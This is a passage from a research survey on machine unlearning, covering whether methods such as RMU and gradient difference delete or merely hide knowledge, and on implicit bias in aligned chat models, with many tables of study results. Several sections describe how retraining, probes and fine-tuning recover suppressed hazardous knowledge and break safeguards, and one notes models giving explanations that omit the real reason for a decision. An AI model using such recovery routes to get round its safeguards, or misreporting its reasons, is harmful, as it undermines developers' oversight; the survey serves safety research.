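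Even the most successful of these methods changed how a model tends to behave and did not try to remove its knowledge. A Claude model that never blackmails anyone in a test still has knowledge of how blackmail works, and it needs that knowledge to help a user who is being blackmailed.

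## Unlearning that hides knowledge and attempts to delete it

Unlearning, unlike safety training, is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as the plot of a series of novels or one person's private details. Most unlearning methods train a finished model a little further, and tests afterward have usually shown that the knowledge was still there.

### How the methods work

Nearly all these methods need two collections of text, a forget set with the unwanted material and a retain set with a sample of what the model should keep.

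The most direct method raises the model's loss on the forget set. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Suppose a model reads "The World Health Organization was founded in" and gives "1948" a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that token is about 0.1, and training that pushes the probability down to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so raising it without restraint can damage the whole model. The usual version, gradient difference, therefore adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

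loss = −L(forget) + α L(retain)

The number α sets how strongly training protects the other knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disturbs the model's activations, which is another name for the representations it computes inside its layers. If h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model, RMU minimises

loss = |h(forget text) − random vector|² + α |h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)|²

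When the unwanted topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise. On other topics they receive roughly what they did before.

Other methods train the model on substitute text. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, using passages in which generic content replaced details specific to the books. A simpler variant trains the model on the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, each written as a statement, for instance that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949.

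These losses reward a change in what the model computes or writes when given inputs from the forget set. None of them depends on where the model stores a fact, and training can often make the rewarded change without altering the stored fact.

### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich called their model "Who's Harry Potter". GPT-4 rated how much knowledge of the books the model's continuations showed, and this Familiarity score was 77% lower than the original Llama 2's.

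Lynch and colleagues ran eight further tests on the unlearned model, and part of the result held up. Its familiarity with Harry Potter also stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, although Llama 2 did poorly in both languages to begin with. Instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered the score less than unlearning did.

On trivia questions, however, the unlearned model still showed much of the knowledge it was meant to lose. It did better than the original on short-answer questions and only slightly worse on questions with two choices. Linear probes found the right answers to the easier questions in its representations as accurately as in the original's. These results support the objection that the Familiarity score, like the projection used to judge hard debiasing, was too closely matched to the method. The model had also lost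 some familiarity with neighbouring subjects that unlearning should have left intact, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the Harry Potter books, about a tenth of the series, which brought Familiarity close to its original level. The fine-tuning may have uncovered hidden knowledge, or it may have taught the model about the books again.

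### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates these two possibilities. It builds on their definition of removal as zero mutual information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. A model trained in a world where the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948 would have slightly different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact completely, it is impossible to tell from U(θ) which of the two worlds the model was trained in. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A rough idea of what the organization is, for example, is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago.

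Nobody can compute this quantity directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attack. Their main example is a list of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened. The facts are close to independent, since knowing the year of the first moon landing is no help in dating the World Health Organization. The test has four steps:

1. Split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
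2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

Retraining can't teach the model the dates in the fifth group, because they don't follow from those in the other four. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to produce such dates, retraining on some of them should remove that tendency for all of them. Any dates in the fifth group that the model recovers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

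To compare methods, Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then computed a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original's. They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method for facts the model had learned in pretraining, which included the dates, school and university subjects, and a benchmark on hazardous science. Retraining recovered the dates even when they ran RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25%.

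The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing among four answers already gives 25%. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. The model would then have 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results differed for facts the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model and then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it remained high for RMU. Guessing would account for most of a rate under 35%, so these two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, as Jain and colleagues had found, so further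 training can easily reverse the changes. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then remove them, and a good score may be only weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

Two checks support the test. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the fifth group after retraining on the other four, so those four groups revealed very little about the fifth. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

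The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write computer code into independent pieces and check whether practising some of them restores the others.

### Clean representations and intact weights

The relearning results conflict with what probes show about RMU. Linear probes do badly at finding the unlearned answers in an RMU model's activations, which suggests that the answers were removed. RMU also scores well in a more elaborate audit. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared a model's representations before and after unlearning. They estimated residual knowledge, the information the two versions share about whether a question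 came from the forget set, by training one linear classifier on each version and requiring the two classifiers to agree. Residual knowledge can't exceed 1 bit if forget and retain questions are equally common.

The table gives their results for a Llama model that was meant to forget some invented authors. Forget quality, the conventional measure, compares the model's output with that of a model trained only on the retain set.

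| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The birthday experiment also used facts added by fine-tuning and a Llama model of the same size, but it ranked the methods in the opposite order. Gradient difference removed most of the information, and RMU removed little. One reason may be that the audit measures whether a representation reveals that a question belongs to the forget set, not whether it contains the answer. A model could lose an author's whole biography and still represent the author's name in a distinctive way. The audit is still of some use, because models with more residual knowledge by its measure were also more vulnerable to attacks, including retraining. On Llama, the audit's correlation with the success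 of retraining was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text.

RMU's design suggests another reason. It trains the model to scramble its activations when the topic comes up, so a probe that reads those activations detects little, whatever the weights contain. Retraining can undo the scrambling. Consistent with this, Suslik and colleagues found that RMU lowered a Llama model's accuracy on the unwanted concepts from 84.4% to 22.8%, slightly below chance, but brief retraining on paragraphs about the same concepts raised it to 70%. So in a language model, unlike in word2vec, the absence of information from the representations doesn't prove that it is gone from the weights.

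The model's internal representations may also still contain the forgotten knowledge. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the usual linear probe with one that writes text. They trained a separate copy of the unlearned model's output layer for each layer, to produce the forgotten answers directly from that layer's activations, and tested it on held-out questions. One question, about a news story, was which year Paul O'Grady had hosted a party for Elton John. A model unlearned with one popular method answered 2004, but the probe read the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end. On the hazardous-science benchmark, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, 31.2% against about 42% for two others, yet the new probe recovered more of the forgotten knowledge from the RMU model than from those two.

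These probes have a weakness that Deeb and Roger's test was designed to avoid. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so the held-out questions may concern authors whose other details were in the probe's training data. Some of the probe's success could come from learning those details.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's output can be silent about something its representations contain. The output layer turns a representation R into one score per token, WR + b, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If moving R in some direction v shifts all the scores equally, then whatever information lies along v never reaches the output. They bound the leak by

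information in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

where ε measures how unequally v shifts the scores, and μ is the average position along v for each possible answer. If ε is zero, nothing leaks, however much the representation contains. The proof shows that this arrangement is possible, and the probes provide evidence that something like it happens in real models.

Their own method, PARS, trains the model against such probes, much as adversarial debiasing trained networks against a gender classifier. It helped only partly. On the news articles, PARS lowered a score for remembered facts from 63.7 to 40.1, but retraining on a small part of the forget set raised it to 45.3. The other methods ended between 49.5 and 57.1.

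### Looking for deletion inside the model

Hong and colleagues looked for the knowledge in the weights. They multiplied individual weight vectors by the model's output vocabulary matrix to see which words each one promotes. In two open models, they found hundreds of "concept vectors", whose words clearly belong to one subject. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, just as safety training had barely changed GPT-2's toxic value vectors. When Hong and colleagues disabled the concept vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to attack.

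The result can be checked only for concepts that have a recognisable vector. A search for such vectors would miss knowledge spread thinly over many weights. An altered concept vector is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than an unaltered one is that it was only suppressed.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers. Their models started from a network pretrained on a large image collection and then learned ten classes, one of which, such as birds, they had to forget. Jang and colleagues identified internal features that respond to birds and edited them in the unlearned model:

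new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

This edit raised accuracy on birds above 80% in at least one of the layers tested for eight of the twelve methods. One of the eight was retraining on the other nine classes, usually the gold standard, where accuracy rose from 0% to 99.6%. The retraining started from the pretrained network, which already had robust features for such classes, as Jang and colleagues explain. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout for a method that resets some layers before retraining them, and they count this as deletion.

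The formula supports a weaker conclusion. The restored values come from the original model, so a high score shows that the later layers still respond to bird features, not that the unlearned model still computes them. Restoring values changes nothing where the two models already match, so a model that kept all its bird features and only stopped using them at the last step could also score 0%. The finding about retraining is still a useful warning, because a model that started from a checkpoint that had already learned the material is a poor baseline for not knowing it.

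In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on much smaller networks. They trained the networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then to stop reporting one feature, B. Each output is zero unless its score plus a number called the bias, which is the same for every input, is positive. For example, if the score is 0.3 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a bias of −0.5 makes the output zero in both cases, and restoring the bias to 0 makes the outputs differ again.

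After suppression in 100 such networks, an input with B got a higher output than one without it 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Restoring the single bias raised this to 81.5%. The first layer of these networks was fixed, so the information about B had to survive there. When Samanta and colleagues let that layer train at full speed too, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the accuracy of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell almost to chance. Training had weakened B inside the network as well as in the output, but more flexible probes could still detect some of it.

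Samanta and colleagues also tried an edit that made the B output larger but no more accurate. The output often responded more strongly when B was absent. A test of hidden knowledge therefore has to check that the recovered answers are right, not just that the model has started to answer.

### Rebuilding the model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues show that training a model to imitate one that never held some knowledge can hide that knowledge without deleting it. They pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned the language much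 faster than the English-only model. They found the same with arithmetic, using models that had to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division.

By contrast, a network with random weights that learned to match the same output picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training a new network on another model's output is called distillation, and it passes on only what shows in that output. This suggests first suppressing the unwanted knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then distilling the result into a fresh network. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. It worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and the distilled model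 was also less robust.

Distilling into a fresh network is nearly as expensive as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − m) × old weights + m × noise

They then repaired the damaged network by distillation. A larger m slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text. It worked less well on an existing model, Gemma 2 with two billion weights. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they had the resources to use only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

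In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data before pretraining to produce models with general knowledge of biology but without the specialised knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of these and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version dropped every document with at least two keywords, which removed about 8% of the pretraining text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights this way, each on 550 billion tokens, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

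They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for biology, quickly broke the safeguards added later but had no effect on the filtered models.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the training data, an approach similar to the substitute-text method, and found no convincing benefit. Some filtered models even did better on the test after fine-tuning on the false documents, perhaps because they had learned what biology questions tend to look like.

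Filtering has limits. A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. The models were also small and not competitive with others of their size, so the result may not carry over to the best current models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the benchmark and its training documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

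Filtering also seems to work only for some targets. When two other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents and disappear with them, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on any particular fact. This is a guess based on a handful of studies, but it would explain why the results differ.

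Editing a finished model is cheaper, and the embedding-layer edits of Suslik and colleagues show what it can currently achieve. Adding their method, EMBER, to RMU lowered Llama's accuracy after retraining from 70% to 47%, averaged over 18 concepts, and adding it to CRISP lowered accuracy from 76% to 52%. With their best combination, which used matrix factorization to edit other layers too, accuracy was 35% after retraining, only about six points higher than before. But accuracy on related subjects fell from 92.4% to 76.4%, so the edit also removed much that the model should have kept. EMBER covers only English tokens, so it might not stop someone who asks about the same concept in another language.

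### Whether suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removal. If nobody can extract a piece of knowledge in practice, leaving it in the weights does little harm, and a model could in principle resist every misleading prompt while still knowing the answer. But they worry that people can't easily confirm such resistance. Testers try a limited number of attacks, and an RMU model that withstood many automated attacks failed against ones people wrote themselves. If the knowledge were removed, testers wouldn't need to search for the one prompt that succeeds.

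How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can filter prompts and answers, and users can't freely retrain the model. Suppression may then be adequate as one safeguard among several. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the company can't recall the copies. The experiment with Wikipedia text shows that a user could also break a safeguard by accident while adapting the model to an unrelated task.

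Unlearning may need to delete personal data to serve its purpose. Goel and colleagues argue that hiding the data does not satisfy European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from discussing a novel has no such obligation.

Suppression can keep a model from using information supplied in its prompt, which deletion can't do. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the unwanted information and then asked about it. The filtered models answered well because they could draw on the passage. Models trained with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations on harmful topics much as RMU does, mostly failed to answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best overall protection, though no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Deeb and Roger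 recommend that developers state whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to reach, and test it accordingly.

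## Bias that remains in aligned chat models

Developers use the same kind of training to teach chat models to avoid voicing social stereotypes and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can therefore look for hidden bias in the same models in which others have looked for hidden knowledge. Most studies of hidden bias compare explicit bias, which a model shows when asked directly about groups, with implicit bias, which shows only in its associations or decisions. Chat models often do well on explicit tests and badly on implicit ones, but it is not always clear what the implicit tests measure.

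### Direct and indirect questions

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, paired explicit prompts with implicit ones. An explicit prompt asks the model how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The implicit version lists "revolver" and "wallet" and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. An unbiased model should reject the explicit statement and, over many implicit prompts, pair "black" with the weapon about half the time.

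The implicit prompt imitates the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. Participants sort words with two keys, and the test measures whether they are faster when, for example, "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words. Many people who sincerely support equality are faster with the stereotyped pairing. With chat models, researchers record which pairings the model picks instead of how fast it responds. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) also counts stereotypes in longer generated text and in decisions as implicit bias. For a model, "implicit" describes the kind of test and doesn't imply an unconscious mind.

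### Human feedback and dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for racism without ever mentioning race. They showed language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writer. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". For each adjective, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", they measured

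P(adjective | "a person who says [tweet] tends to be")

and compared the results for the two dialects. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". The adjectives they most associated with the dialect were all negative.

The team compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, to see what that training had changed. The favourability scale runs from −2 to 2.

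| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt, favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert, favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, which widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. Neither covert measure changed significantly, so there is no clear evidence that the covert stereotypes got worse. The comparison used only nine prompts per condition, so it could have missed a modest change. The two models may also differ in more than human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues think the covert stereotypes survived because the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

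Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures don't estimate real harm, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the effect.

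### Models that pass the explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, studied eight chat models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing benchmarks. When a question gave too little information to answer, for instance, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The team then gave the models lists of words to label with one of two groups, and computed

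bias = (share of group A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven it labelled "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences, for a bias score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. In another run, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1. Across the models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

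They also wrote decision tasks to match the word lists. In one, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Overall, decisions were less biased than word associations, and models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word lists. Bias also shrank when the team asked a yes-or-no question about one person. GPT-4 then approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time. Choosing between two people apparently brings out a preference that a model doesn't show when judging one person alone.

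### Following the training step by step

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of alignment training, because they usually differ in other ways. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion weights, using DPO on a public dataset of human preferences for harmless replies. They tested the models every 100 steps until one kind of bias had almost disappeared. Explicit bias fell towards zero, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range. This is the most direct evidence that alignment training can remove a stereotype from a model's stated opinions but leave it in the model's associations. However, the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might also reduce implicit bias.

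In the implicit test, a model receives ten names, five from each of two groups, and uses them to fill two blanks, for example one next to a pleasant word and one next to an unpleasant word. The answer counts as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model must agree or disagree with the same sentence, written with the groups in place of the names. The table shows the share of two commercial models' answers that were stereotyped.

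| Stereotype | GPT-4o, implicit | GPT-4o, explicit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implicit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Disability | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gender and career | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Gender and occupation | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Gender and science | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

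The two kinds of score have different baselines. On the implicit test, a model that picked two names at random would score 5/10 × 5/9, or about 0.28, and one that always picked one name from each group, in random order, would score 0.5. The race scores are therefore not evidence of a stereotype, but most of the others are well above what chance could produce.

Zhao and colleagues also report that implicit bias rises with size in base models, to about 0.72 in a Llama model with 405 billion weights, while explicit bias falls to 0.03. Some of the rise may reflect ability more than prejudice, since a weak model that doesn't understand the task will answer nearly at random.

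### Seven tasks and nine kinds of bias

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026), a larger study from the company Enkrypt AI, suggests that dividing bias into explicit and implicit leaves out a lot. The study gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi-K2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and nationality. A model's score is the share of the prompts it answered for which it made a stereotyped choice.

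| Task | Type | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or benefit | Explicit | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | Explicit | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Write a longer text | Between the two | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pick how a story continues | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
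| Assign two people to two jobs | Implicit | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Kumar and colleagues' results show that the same model can look prejudiced or fair depending on the task. They conclude that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, but their results don't support this as a general rule. The most explicit task produced some of the highest bias scores, and four of the seven models averaged higher on explicit tasks than on implicit ones. Refusals also hide part of the bias, since the models refused an average of 16.1% of the prompts about roles and benefits, and the score excludes those responses.

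The models also refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones. On fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, they refused 13.6% of the negative descriptions and 3.4% of the positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. If training penalises insults but not the matching compliments, it leaves half of the stereotype in place. For example, a model may decline to call a Chamar, a member of a historically oppressed caste, "polluted" but still call a Brahmin "pure".

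Caste has one published benchmark and had an average score of 0.73, while race has seven and had an average of 0.61. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers work hardest on the biases that benchmarks measure. But gender, which has eight benchmarks, scored the same as geography, which has one.

### When a model overlooks race

Sun and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of the gap. They gave 9,232 prompts to the base and aligned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share for implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%.

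The words "black" and "white" can refer to race or colour, and the aligned model seemed to read them as colours. When the prompt told it to consider them purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%.

To test this reading, the team took the smaller Llama 3 model, with eight billion weights, and copied its representation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt. They pasted it into a new prompt that asks whether a hidden word refers to race or colour, and computed

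race blindness = rise in P(colour) − rise in P(race)

| Source of the representation | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no explanation | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model represented the ambiguous words as colours, while the base model represented both meanings. But when given names, the aligned model represented race more strongly than the base model did. Alignment had changed when the model used the concept of race, without deleting it. Sun and colleagues propose that the safeguards against racist answers start to work only once the model has represented race, so an ambiguous prompt gets past them.

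If so, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias, and it did. Copying representations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts lowered the rate of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. The edit worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18 of 32. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the rate to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked equally well, but training just the later layers lowered the rate only to 58.7%.

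Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5% with training in the early layers and to 0.5% with training in all layers. But the model trained in all layers failed to give a proper answer to 16.8% of the questions on a standard bias benchmark, compared with 3.7% for the model trained in the early layers and 0.7% for the original model.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The fine-tuning examples often mention discrimination, so they may have taught the model to avoid stereotypes as well as to notice race. The copying experiment doesn't have this problem, and its effect was smaller. The smaller model also started with an explicit bias of 61.1%, so its safeguards were poor even when race was obvious. And if the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the old association of darkness with evil more than a belief about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an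 answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial.

Even on the narrowest reading, the result counts against the idea that deeper deletion always fixes the problem. Applying concept erasure to race would not break the link between the colour black and guilt, and it might disable the safeguard that depends on recognising race. Bai and colleagues similarly warn against a "race-blind" model, because it could not detect stereotypes in other people's writing.

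### Removing the influence of race on hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. The models treated the groups almost equally when given a short, generic prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding details about a real employer, or telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models never mentioned race or gender when explaining their decisions, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

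The edit resembles hard debiasing. At each layer, it finds a direction u of length 1 from the difference between the average representations of two groups, after rescaling the coordinates. It then changes every representation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average projections on u. If the averages are 2 and 6, every representation ends up with a projection of 4. Hard debiasing would set it to 0, which in this example is typical of neither group. In early trials, setting the projection to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, which is why Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint.

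The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the edit generalises, because the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralise the effect of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts. A nonlinear classifier might well still find race in the edited representations, but the researchers did not train a new classifier on them.

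The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the hiring task, the model already detects an applicant's race, which shouldn't affect its decision, so removing differences between applicants along the race direction helps. In the word task, the model has to detect a possible racial meaning before it can avoid a racist answer. Together, the results conflict with any general rule that a fair model should represent race less, or that it should represent race more.

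The two studies do agree that models can favour Black people. With names in the prompt, Sun and colleagues' aligned model paired Black people with bad things less than half the time, and Karvonen and Marks' models favoured Black applicants. Alignment training may push models to overcorrect when they recognise race. If so, making a hiring model more aware of race could widen the gap. Neither team tried its edit on the other's task, which would test this.

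### Whether associations predict decisions

The main objection to word-association tests is that a model may complete a stereotyped pairing because it knows the stereotype, but not use the stereotype when making a decision. Some prompts come close to requesting stereotypes, such as the one in Kumar and colleagues' job-assignment task, which instructs the model to go by "common societal perceptions". *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT completes one of Bai and colleagues' word lists. When asked whether it could be wrong, ChatGPT replies that it had read the prompt as calling for stereotypes. One such reply is weak evidence, since a model's explanation of its own reasons may be made up.

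Bai and colleagues found that, in GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may have made its decision fit the list it had just written. The decision tasks also closely mirrored the word lists, which the team acknowledges may limit how far the result applies to real decisions.

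The hiring results are a harder problem for the association tests. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one, as the associations would predict. Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the other direction. They tested different models and asked for a verdict on one résumé, whereas Bai and colleagues asked for a choice between two people. Still, predictions based only on the association scores would have been wrong about who was at a disadvantage in the second study. Word vectors had the same problem, because hard debiasing made one system fairer and another less fair.

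Association scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
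| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, while the Claude Opus 4.1 comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not weaken associations in general, since words such as "cause", which is neutral but usually appears near bad things, kept their negative associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training, and they caution that a lower score might not mean less bias elsewhere. The hiring study supports this caution. Asking models to reason step by step removed the racial gap in one realistic setting, but the gap came back when the prompt also demanded a top-10% candidate.

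Measuring decisions directly avoids some of these difficulties. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) proposes giving agents invented personas from different groups, having them make decisions in set scenarios, and comparing the results between groups. In their commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) call for a public registry of biases in AI models, built on a shared set of indirect tests. They also want developers to give outside researchers copies of models from successive stages of training, so that the researchers can repeat Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step test on large commercial models.

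## Findings of fairness research that alignment research used late or not at all

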